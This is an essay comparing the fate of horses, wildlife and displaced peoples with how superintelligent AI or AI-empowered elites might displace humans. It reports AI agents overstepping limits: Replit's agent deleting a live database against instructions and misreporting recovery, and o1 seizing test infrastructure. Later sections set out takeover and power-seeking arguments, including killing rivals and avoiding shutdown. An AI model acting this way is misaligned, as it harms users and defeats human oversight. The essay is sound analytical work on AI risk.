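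The first petrol tractors weighed ten tonnes or more and were too big for most farms. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes how Ford brought out a small model during the First World War and cut its price from $625 to $395 in 1922. Early tractors were good at ploughing but could not weed between rows of growing corn, so many farmers still needed horses. In 1925 International Harvester began selling a tractor that could do both, and in the 1930s tractors replaced horses wholesale.

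Farmers also saved land by giving up horses and mules, which ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow. They put some of that land to other uses and let some revert to grass or forest. This is Swanson's condition applied to a domestic animal, since the horse was no longer worth the land it needed.

The decline came partly from farmers breeding fewer horses and partly from slaughter. From 1948 to 1958, the number killed for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equalled about 40% of the fall in the farm population. By Wright's test, losing his horses would have ruined a farmer in 1920, while many farmers in 1956 would hardly have noticed. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules that year used them on fewer than ten days.

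Horses did not die out, however. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the population's low point to the 1970s, followed by a slow recovery. Americans now keep most of their horses for riding, sport or company, and a 1971 law protects those that roam free on public land. Affection and recreation preserved the species after its main use had gone, but the population at its lowest was far smaller than the working population had been. The remaining horses probably had easier lives than those that had pulled ploughs.

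### Selling wild animals to save them

Some conservationists conclude that wild animals should earn money for the people who live near them. The vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, is one of their best examples. Hunters killed it for its fine wool until perhaps 10,000 remained in the 1960s. Andean villagers now have the right to round up wild vicuñas, shear them and sell the fleece, and the population has reached several hundred thousand. Because the fleece grows back, villagers can keep earning money from a living vicuña, which gives them a reason to keep poachers away.

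But trade explains only part of the vicuña's recovery. Andean governments agreed to ban hunting and the wool trade in 1969, and the vicuña was already recovering well when legal shearing became common. Poachers still shoot vicuñas because that is quicker than catching them. Roundups frighten and sometimes injure the animals, and villagers receive only a small share of the price of a finished coat.

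The southern white rhino has a similar history. Fewer than 100 were left around 1900, and a state reserve in South Africa protected them for decades before rangers began moving rhinos to other parks in the 1960s. Trophy hunting, tourism and live sales later gave private landowners a reason to buy them. By the early 2020s there were more than 15,000, many on private land. But demand for their horn also gave poachers a reason to kill them, and guards are expensive. The South African rancher John Hume bred about 2,000 rhinos, hoping to sell their horn, but the international trade remained illegal. When he put the herd up for auction in 2023, nobody bid. The rhinos he had bred for profit came to depend on a conservation group, African Parks, which bought them to return them to the wild.

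The two economic models differ most on elephants. Africa's elephant population fell from about 1.34 million in 1979 to 609,000 in 1989. Clark's model seemed to fit, because ivory sold for more than $140 a kilogram in Japan while poachers received $5 to $10, and an elephant population can grow by only about 6% a year. Governments banned the international ivory trade from 1990, hoping to lower the price and make poaching less profitable.

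Swanson thought this was the wrong remedy. Each elephant needs about half a square kilometre of good grazing and may trample crops, so a government that earns little from elephants has little reason to guard them or leave them land. Sudan, the Central African Republic, Tanzania and Zambia lost most of their elephants in that decade and spent an average of only about $15 per square kilometre on their parks. Recorded numbers rose in Botswana and Zimbabwe. Swanson wanted owners to earn more from elephants, though he accepted that a higher price speeds up the killing where nobody controls hunting.

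The elephant counts are weaker support than they look. Botswana's count rose from 20,000 to 68,000 in ten years, but a population growing at 6% a year would not double in that time. Migration or better counting probably explains much of the increase.

### Livestock on wild land

People displace many wild animals to raise farmed ones, so habitat destruction and farming overlap, though they are often presented as alternatives. According to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*, livestock occupy 26% of the world's land, and farmers use a third of all arable land to grow feed. Pasture covers 70% of the deforested part of the Amazon, so jaguars that lose their forest there usually lose it to cattle.

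This has happened to people as well. In the American South, white planters took land from Native Americans and forced enslaved Africans to work it. So a stronger party that has a use for some people may still drive others out, and may do so to make better use of the people it exploits.

The link also means that an invention could help wild animals but leave farmed ones worse off. Some studies predict that growing meat from cells in factories could free up to 99% of the land that meat production now uses. Some of that land could return to wildlife. There would be far fewer cattle, just as there were far fewer horses after the tractor replaced them.

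### Secure numbers and good lives

Whether that would be bad for cattle depends on whether one cares more about how many there are or how they live. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them raised for meat and only about six weeks old. Chickens are the bird least at risk of extinction, but the demand that keeps them so numerous also makes it profitable to crowd them together and kill them young. A farmer has reason to keep a chicken healthy enough to sell, but any comfort beyond that usually costs money.

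A wild orangutan finds its own food, chooses its mates and raises its young. It may go hungry or fall ill, but nobody profits from keeping it in a cage too small to turn around in. However, it can't stop people from clearing its forest when the price of palm oil rises. Similarly, people whose work machines had taken over would be free of an employer's demands, but the employer would no longer have a reason to keep them.

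## Would a superintelligence harm humans as a side effect?

A superintelligence with no feelings about people could still kill them by taking the land, energy and sunlight they need, much as planters harm orangutans by clearing forest. It is less clear that it would. Killing everyone would add very little to the resources of a machine that could reach the whole solar system, so this kind of harm is more likely early on, while the machine still depends on the Earth and wants resources quickly. But people could also fight back then or build a second AI, and an AI that killed them to prevent this would be doing so deliberately, not as a side effect.

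### Why an AI might want what people have

A planter clears forest because he wants to grow a particular crop. An AI might have almost any goal, so it isn't obvious that it would want anything people have. The usual reason for thinking it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for nearly every goal. Bostrom defined it in a 2012 paper. An AI that designs medicines and an AI that makes paperclips would both get more done with more electricity, computers and raw materials, and neither could pursue its goal if someone switched it off.

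Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proved that an agent usually has more of it when more options are open to it. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the AI must stay on to get its favourite in two cases out of three. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would prefer to shut down in only one case out of 100.

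The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that such results prove too little. Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and most agents that do pursue it stop far short of ruling the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AIs will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they care so little about the consequences that they would do it to gain power.

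Thorstad also objects to predicting behaviour by counting rankings. A man who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most ways of shuffling the values he puts on these acts would favour a crime. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values weren't assigned at random. An AI's values aren't random either, since they come from training. Thorstad then imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI can only count sheep. By Turner's method of counting, most AIs would choose to go there and stay. If a clever AI would instead see little difference between counting sheep and being off, the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do.

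Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, accepts that AIs may tend to keep their options open. But according to Thorstad, he doubts this would lead them to disempower people, since that could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agreed that instrumental convergence often predicts little, because agents want different kinds of power. An agent that would be happy with most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the power to bring about the few it likes. He proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

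But he found that near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents whatever they wanted. The exceptions are agents that already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to how a superintelligence that could overpower everyone would behave than to how one AI among many rough equals would.

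Tarsney did not claim that real AIs will have random goals, so Thorstad's point about training still stands. Thorstad tested it on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can try out drugs. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how a far more capable AI would act, because an agent can know what people value without valuing it, just as the planter can know that other people love orangutans without loving them himself.

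The argument for side-effect harm therefore assumes that somebody builds an AI that has very large ambitions and gives people no weight. If training reliably prevents this, people have much less to fear from side effects.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

An AI's designers might leave people's interests out by accident. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose instructions cover only some of the things people care about. Its model describes the world as L quantities, such as food, clean air and free time, each with a lowest possible level. People are better off when any of these rises, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The AI's objective includes only J of the quantities, where J is smaller than L. The AI keeps raising its score for as long as it can, and nobody changes its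 objective.

They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity omitted from the AI's objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective. That would increase its score, so the world could not yet have reached its final state.

In this invented example, an AI manages a valley of 10 square kilometres, where people need both electricity and food. Solar panels cover x square kilometres and farms cover y:

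x + y = 10

People's welfare is electricity (x) multiplied by food (y), so each is worthless to them without the other. The AI's objective is x alone.

| Solar panels (x) | Farmland (y) | AI's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose an AI is scored only on how much solar power it generates in a farming valley. At first it makes people better off, because they were short of electricity. Once panels cover half the valley, each new one does people more harm by replacing crops than good by adding power, but the AI's score keeps rising until no farmland is left. The AI removes the farms only because they occupy land where panels could go. Its score leaves out the lost food, much as a planter's accounts include the palm oil he sells but not the apes that used to live on the land.

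Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that chooses what to show its users. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in its objective. Total welfare rises for a while, then levels off and falls. In the researchers' simulation, welfare eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four the owners chose.

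Something can reach its lowest level without disaster if that level is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and that at least one omitted quantity can fall very low.

Both results assume that the AI never stops and that people never correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better by changing either assumption. If the AI has to leave every quantity omitted from its objective unchanged, a higher score always means higher welfare, though building an AI that avoids affecting a long and partly unknown list of things is hard. People can also keep updating the objective to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than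 people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. A superintelligence might easily break the last two conditions.

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI that gets a large reward for reaching its goal and, by mistake, a small one for reaching a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the goal, the AI goes a very long time without reward, but it can stay on the stepping stone and collect the small reward at every step. If the goal gives a reward of 100 once every 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 per step, so a stepping stone that gives 5 per step yields fifty times as much. Similarly, an AI that got a small reward for gathering energy during training might keep gathering it indefinitely and neglect the job the energy was for.

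### Damage by AI agents so far

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the agent and had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

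The agent did this damage in the course of its work, without being asked to. But it gained nothing it could use by deleting the records, so the damage was more like an accident than like clearing a forest to plant crops. The incident is good evidence that an agent with wide access can destroy things its user has told it to protect, but it does little to show that agents will compete with people for resources.

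An earlier test of OpenAI's o1 model is closer to instrumental convergence. The testers asked it to break into a program, which had failed to start because of a fault in their set-up. The model searched the network, found that it could control the system that ran the test programs, and started a new copy of the broken one with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky described the test in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argued that training an AI to solve harder problems also trains it to be more persistent. The model gained extra control as a means to its goal, but nobody else needed what it took. Neither case involved an agent taking something that people depended on because it had a use for it, as the planter does.

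### How much would an AI gain by killing everyone?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them. Plants and animals contain energy, and an AI could burn them as fuel. It could mine asteroids as well, so however large the universe is, the AI would gain from burning living things if they contain more energy than it takes to collect them. An AI might also build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light, and the Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

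Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied under Soares's post that Soares should have used numbers. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100.

Soares recalled that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day, though he said he hadn't checked the figure for years. This also suggests that the gain would be small, since an AI that burned every living thing on Earth would get a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight.

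Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he considered pure indifference a less likely cause than war, especially war between AIs, in which one side might need to take resources from people to win. An AI might also want something more specific, such as to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, or might dislike people. He argued that the gain from killing people is so small that even a slight preference for or against their survival would matter more than that gain.

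Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that did not care about people at all. He also doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Much of what Soares and Christiano said is compatible, since Soares was explaining what complete indifference would lead to and Christiano doubted that an AI would be completely indifferent.

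### The Earth's share of sunlight

Sunlight gives a way to check how little the Earth is worth to an AI with access to the whole solar system. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance to the Earth, d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². The Earth's share of the light is therefore:

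πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 × 10^6 metres and its distance from the Sun is about 1.5 × 10^11 metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. That is near the top of Christiano's range.

Some people conclude that a superintelligence would let the Earth keep its sunlight. Yudkowsky replied that the Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault won't send somebody $77 just because he can afford to, Yudkowsky argued, since he could spend it in billions of different ways and has no reason to pick this one unless he wants to.

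Farmers leave awkward corners of fields unploughed because working them costs more than the crop would be worth. But the part of a Dyson sphere between the Sun and the Earth wouldn't be awkward to build, and leaving it out might even take extra effort, because the gap would have to follow the Earth around the Sun.

Swanson's rule for a hectare of land applies to sunlight too: people could keep their sunlight by working for the AI only if what they made with that sunlight was worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, this didn't save horses from the glue factory, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on.

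Yudkowsky's reply assumes an AI that wants all the sunlight it can get. He expects companies to build one because lazy AIs don't make money. He wrote that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with a single solar panel, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect hard-working AIs, but a weaker reason to expect AIs with no limit to what they want, because an AI that took resources its owners needed would also be a failure, if they noticed in time.

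### Speed and waste heat

The half-a-billionth share applies to an AI that already controls the solar system. A new superintelligence would have its computers, power stations and factories on Earth, alongside eight billion people, and would need those facilities to get anywhere else. At that stage, people would occupy a large part of everything it could reach.

Rapid growth could also make the planet too hot for them. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer object radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If machines add heat at a rate P to the sunlight the Earth absorbs, S, the planet's temperature rises from T to:

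T × (1 + P/S)^(1/4)

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (–18°C), which is colder than the ground because of the greenhouse effect. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, enough to warm the planet by a hundredth of a degree. Using a hundred times as much would warm it by about 1 degree, and a thousand times as much by about 10 degrees, not counting further warming from the extra water vapour that warmer air would hold. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years.

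Waste heat is mainly a problem for energy from nuclear reactions or fuels. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. An AI on Earth that wanted vastly more power would therefore have to displace people or make their surroundings hotter, unless it was willing to wait until it could build in space.

Christiano thought wrecking the climate through rapid industrial growth was a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping the Earth fit for people would delay an AI by about a month. He put the delay at only hours or days under MIRI's view of how fast AI will develop, which he found implausible.

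A month's delay hardly matters to a single AI with billions of years ahead of it, but it could matter a great deal to several AIs in a race, because one that got a few days ahead might end up with most of the resources. The AIs would then be like rival whaling crews in the open ocean. People would die even though the AIs as a group gained almost nothing by hurrying.

### Trading with people or keeping out of their way

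In the comparison with wildlife, the AI has no use for people. Those who compare humans to ants often add that the AI wouldn't bother to negotiate with humans. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this mistakes the reason people don't trade with ants. She estimated that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, less than a human cleaner would charge. Ants could also clear out pipes or look for leaks inside walls. People don't hire them because they can't explain the job to an ant or promise to pay it. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't have this problem.

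Grace accepts that machines may eventually do everything better than people can, in which case humans would have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer humans. But even somebody with no useful skills can agree to get out of the way. If people could promise ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, they would have less reason to poison them. Humans, unlike orangutans, can make such a deal, so an AI that wanted their land might find it easier to move them than to kill them. This helps only if people have somewhere to go, and Native Americans could move west only until settlers wanted that land too.

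Machines may also prefer to live somewhere other than Earth. Orangutans and oil palms both do best in warm, wet lowlands, but a computer needs neither soil nor air. In space it could have constant sunlight and shed its heat without warming the Earth. Most of what an AI could use is not on Earth, since the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, as *on eating the sun* (2025) notes. But people depend on the Sun too, and living apart doesn't protect the weaker party if the stronger one takes something both rely on.

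One argument that AI and humans could coexist stably is that people neither farm nor wipe out most species they come across. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish usually swims around it. Fighting has downsides for the stronger side too, so avoiding the weaker side is often easier. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI both to kill people and to avoid them, so we can't predict from ability alone which it would choose.

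Most species that people leave alone live in places people have little use for, such as the deep sea. Animals have fared much worse on land that people wanted. Humans live on or use much of the land that an Earth-bound AI would start with, so their position is closer to that of orangutans, whose forests people have cleared, than to that of deep-sea jellyfish.

### Rivals and pests

People also kill animals on purpose to protect their property. Between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in Hobart in 1936. People similarly wiped out the wolf in Britain and in almost all of the United States outside Alaska.

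Shepherds try to get rid of wolves because they would be better off without them, which is different from both farming and habitat loss. One kind of harm can also lead to another. Orangutans that have lost their forest sometimes eat young oil palms, and plantation workers have killed them for it.

Soares gave a reason to think an AI would see people as rivals. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously threaten the first. He thought the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to stop them building another. People could also attack its data centres or cut off its electricity, whereas orangutans pose no comparable threat to palm-oil companies.

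Christiano expected this motive to weaken as the AI grew stronger. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that several superintelligent guards for every human would need few resources compared with the energy it takes to keep the human alive.

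An AI weak enough to fear people would probably also need them to run its power stations and make its computer chips, just as farmers needed horses before they had tractors. The risk of deliberate extermination would therefore be highest after machines could maintain themselves but before the AI was strong enough to ignore human resistance. In that period, humans would be more like wolves, which people killed deliberately as a threat to livestock, than orangutans, which die when people clear their forests. Nobody knows how long the period would last, and an AI that improved very quickly might pass through it in days.

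People who are only in an AI's way would be safe in a desert that nobody wants, but people in the position of wolves would not, because they are rivals who could build another AI there. They could bargain by letting the AI take away their means of building a competitor, and an AI with no other reason to harm them might then leave them alone. But if it later wanted their land, they would have given up their best means of resisting.

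## Would an elite that needs no workers displace other people?

An elite whose machines did all its work and fighting could displace other people without wishing them harm. It would lose most of its practical reasons for looking after them but would still compete with them for land and energy. The extent of the displacement would depend on who owned those resources and whether everyone else's votes still counted. A human elite is harder to predict than an AI with no feelings about people, because it might be fond of them, hate them or want them as servants.

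### Why rulers and employers look after people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money by working, paying taxes and buying things, and they can remove those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, since educated people earn more. A technology company that is short of engineers pays them well and may offer perks such as a laundry service.

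AI would undermine the financial reason in stages. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Companies would first hire fewer juniors, then lay off the ones they had, then replace increasingly senior managers as the systems improved. A boss who kept his staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors who didn't. Robots would later replace manual workers too. With few wages left to tax, governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the businesses that use AI. In 2022, taxes on companies made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

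A school would then cost the government money and bring none back. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody in power would have a reason to fund the school.

The threat of revolt would weaken as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits on a government that relies on human soldiers and police. They may overthrow a government that treats the population they come from too badly, or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Machines that always obeyed would remove both limits, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

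Weapons have changed who holds power before. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small class of charioteers could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. An army of drones controlled by a few people would presumably move power back towards a small class.

### Countries that live off oil

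Some governments already depend little on their citizens for money. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it relies mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. Because this income doesn't depend on how educated the citizens are, the government has less reason to educate them, and countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others.

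But the results vary widely. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's faced a credible threat of revolt and spent money to prevent one.

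Norway did better still. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 for every citizen. Drago and Laine's best-case scenario for a world without work is a society like Norway's but richer and more unequal, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can move up in society.

These cases show that a government that doesn't need people's taxes can still treat them well if they can vote or rebel. Drago and Laine doubt that rebellion would work against a state with AI surveillance and drones, so they put most of their hope in democracy. They also expect the incentive to neglect people to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and it has to prepare for its oil to run out.

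However, neglect alone does not displace people. A ruler who ignores a village may leave its people poor, but they still have their fields. To displace them, he or somebody else must want the land.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could be displaced without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence gradually as companies and governments each do what seems to be in their interest. Today people influence what the economy produces because they earn and spend most of the money. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI takes over the work, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. Those companies can use their growing wealth to lobby against any law that would slow the change.

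A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them, which could weaken democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. They compare people in such an economy to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor control. The comparison shows how powerless people would be, but by Wright's test it is the wrong one, because a farmer needs his cattle and this economy would not need people.

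*Gradual Disempowerment* also allows for a future with no human elite, in which power passes to the AI systems themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such scenarios depend on uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment might cause unrest, and companies with no customers might stop paying for new data centres, and either could interrupt that progress. Drago and Laine answer the worry about customers by arguing that companies could trade with one another, with governments and with the very rich.

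### When wages fall and rents rise

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, modelled what happens to wages when machines can do everything workers do. In their model, output depends on the total amount of labour, human and machine, and on whatever else production requires. If people can build more of everything else, such as factories, wages need not fall, because each worker has as much equipment as before. But if production needs land, which nobody can build more of, adding machines eventually lowers wages, and the landowners take the gains.

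In this invented example, a region has 100 workers and 100 plots of land. Its yearly output, in thousands of dollars, is:

40 × √(T × L)

Here T is the number of plots and L is the number of workers, including machines. Employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, and tenants pay for a plot what one more plot would add:

wage = 20 × √(T / L)

rent = 20 × √(L / T)

Each human worker also needs a quarter of a plot for a home, at the same rent as other land. For simplicity, homes don't reduce the 100 plots available for production.

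| Machines | Yearly wage | Yearly rent per plot | Yearly rent for a home | Left after housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 300 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 800 | $6,667 | $60,000 | $15,000 | –$8,333 |

Adding one machine to the original workforce lowers each wage by about $100 and raises the rent of each plot by about $100, so the landowners gain the $10,000 that the workers lose. With 300 machines, total output has doubled, but a worker's whole wage goes on housing. With 800, workers can't afford to live there. Their landlords may evict them without any ill will, simply because other tenants will pay more. Electricity would work the same way if machines needed more of it than power companies could supply.

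Wages could rise for years while people still did the jobs that machines couldn't, and then fall. Drago and Laine quote the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who guessed that the chance of wages dropping below what people need to survive was about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

Korinek and Stiglitz think governments could prevent the harm by taxing land and other resources in fixed supply. Unlike a wage tax, which may discourage work, a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. In the example with 300 machines, landowners collect $4 million a year. Paying each worker $15,000 would cost $1.5 million and leave the workers as well off as they were at the start. The landowners would keep $2.5 million, more than the $2 million they collected before the machines came.

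So there is enough money to compensate everyone, but Korinek and Stiglitz set aside the political question of whether the winners would agree to pay. If workers had lost their votes and their power to strike, the landowners could refuse.

The initial ownership of land also matters. If each worker in the example owned one plot, the first 300 machines would raise his income from $40,000 to $50,000. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that people may have to be barred from selling their land and energy rights to superintelligent machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Otherwise many would sell for a good price and later be unable to afford to buy anything back. Even without starvation, they suggest, the population could then shrink simply because people couldn't afford the space and schooling they wanted for their children.

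### Sheep and tenants in the Scottish Highlands

In the Highland Clearances, landlords removed people they no longer needed. Between about 1760 and 1860, they evicted the inhabitants of entire districts in the north of Scotland, often to make room for sheep. Sheep farming needed little labour, and the historian Devine (1987) gives the recommended ratio as one shepherd to 600 sheep. Sheep farming also paid well. Rents on the Glengarry estate rose from £732 in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802 (Cameron 2015, *The Highland Clearances*).

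At first the landlords wanted to keep the people but move them elsewhere. They moved many to the coast and gave them plots too small to support them, so that they had to earn money by fishing or by making kelp, an alkali extracted from seaweed and used in soap and glass. By 1815 the kelp industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people, and the landlords made huge profits from it. They also raised regiments for the army by promising land to men who joined. In 1803 they persuaded Parliament to make emigration more expensive, claiming to be worried about conditions on the ships.

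Then the price of kelp fell from about £10 a ton in 1810 to less than £4 in 1828, and the army needed fewer men after the Napoleonic Wars. Landlords came to see the communities they had created as "redundant". When the potato crop failed in 1846, landlords feared having to pay to feed their tenants. Many gave tenants a choice between eviction alone and eviction with a paid passage to North America or Australia. Landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people to emigrate during the famine.

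Within half a century, the landlords went from lobbying against emigration to paying for it, mainly because their tenants' work had lost its value. Highland chiefs had once given families land in return for fighting, and many tenants still believed this gave them a right to stay, but most had no lease and the law didn't recognise the claim. The cost of famine relief also gave landlords a reason to remove people they might otherwise have ignored. An elite that had to pay everyone an income might likewise come to prefer having fewer people to pay.

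Historians have corrected the popular picture of the Clearances in ways that weaken the parallel. Devine describes five kinds of clearance, and in the south and east of the Highlands the new farms employed many of the people they displaced. The region was very poor before the evictions. Sutherland's population rose from 20,774 in 1755 to 25,518 in 1831, even though landlords there moved nearly 10,000 people in the most notorious clearances. *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (Dublin Review of Books, 2007) quotes the historian Eric Richards, who saw the Clearances as the harshest of many attempted "solutions" to the problem of keeping a population on poor land. Many Highlanders would probably have had to leave even under kinder landlords.

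Cameron writes that research has also disproved historians' earlier view that the tenants hardly resisted. At Sollas in North Uist, for example, more than 600 people tried to resist eviction in 1849. Newspapers reported such events, and public sympathy helped the government pass an act that gave small tenants a secure right to their land. The act passed in 1886, about thirty years after the worst evictions had ended.

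### Settlers who wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settler colonies, such as Australia and the United States, differed from colonies that Europeans set up mainly to profit from local labour. Settlers came to stay, and they chiefly wanted the land of the people already there. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) described this as a logic of elimination, which can lead to genocide but is not the same thing. Settlers can also destroy a society while its members survive, for example by taking its children to raise as settlers or by breaking up land it holds in common.

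In 1887 the United States Congress began dividing Native American reservations into private plots. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of the land they held when this began, partly through sales. Korinek and Stiglitz's proposed ban on selling would guard against losses like these, but someone with enough power could repeal it.

Other historians think Wolfe separated land from labour too sharply. Zwiers (2025), in *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?*, points to plantations, whose owners wanted both. In the early nineteenth century, the Dutch colonial officer Johannes van den Bosch bought a plantation on Java and described the land around it as an empty wilderness, even though he put local people to work there. Many historians also count colonies where settlers remained a minority as settler colonies.

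This is a fair objection to Wolfe's account of the past, but a weaker one to the comparison with AI. Van den Bosch used local people because somebody had to work his land. An elite with enough machines could take the land and exclude the people.

### Votes against data centres

AI companies already compete with other people for resources on a small scale. Their data centres take up land, use a great deal of electricity and often need water for cooling. The owners have nothing against the neighbours, so if electricity bills rise or a well runs low, the harm is a side effect.

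In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) also mentions land use and local control.

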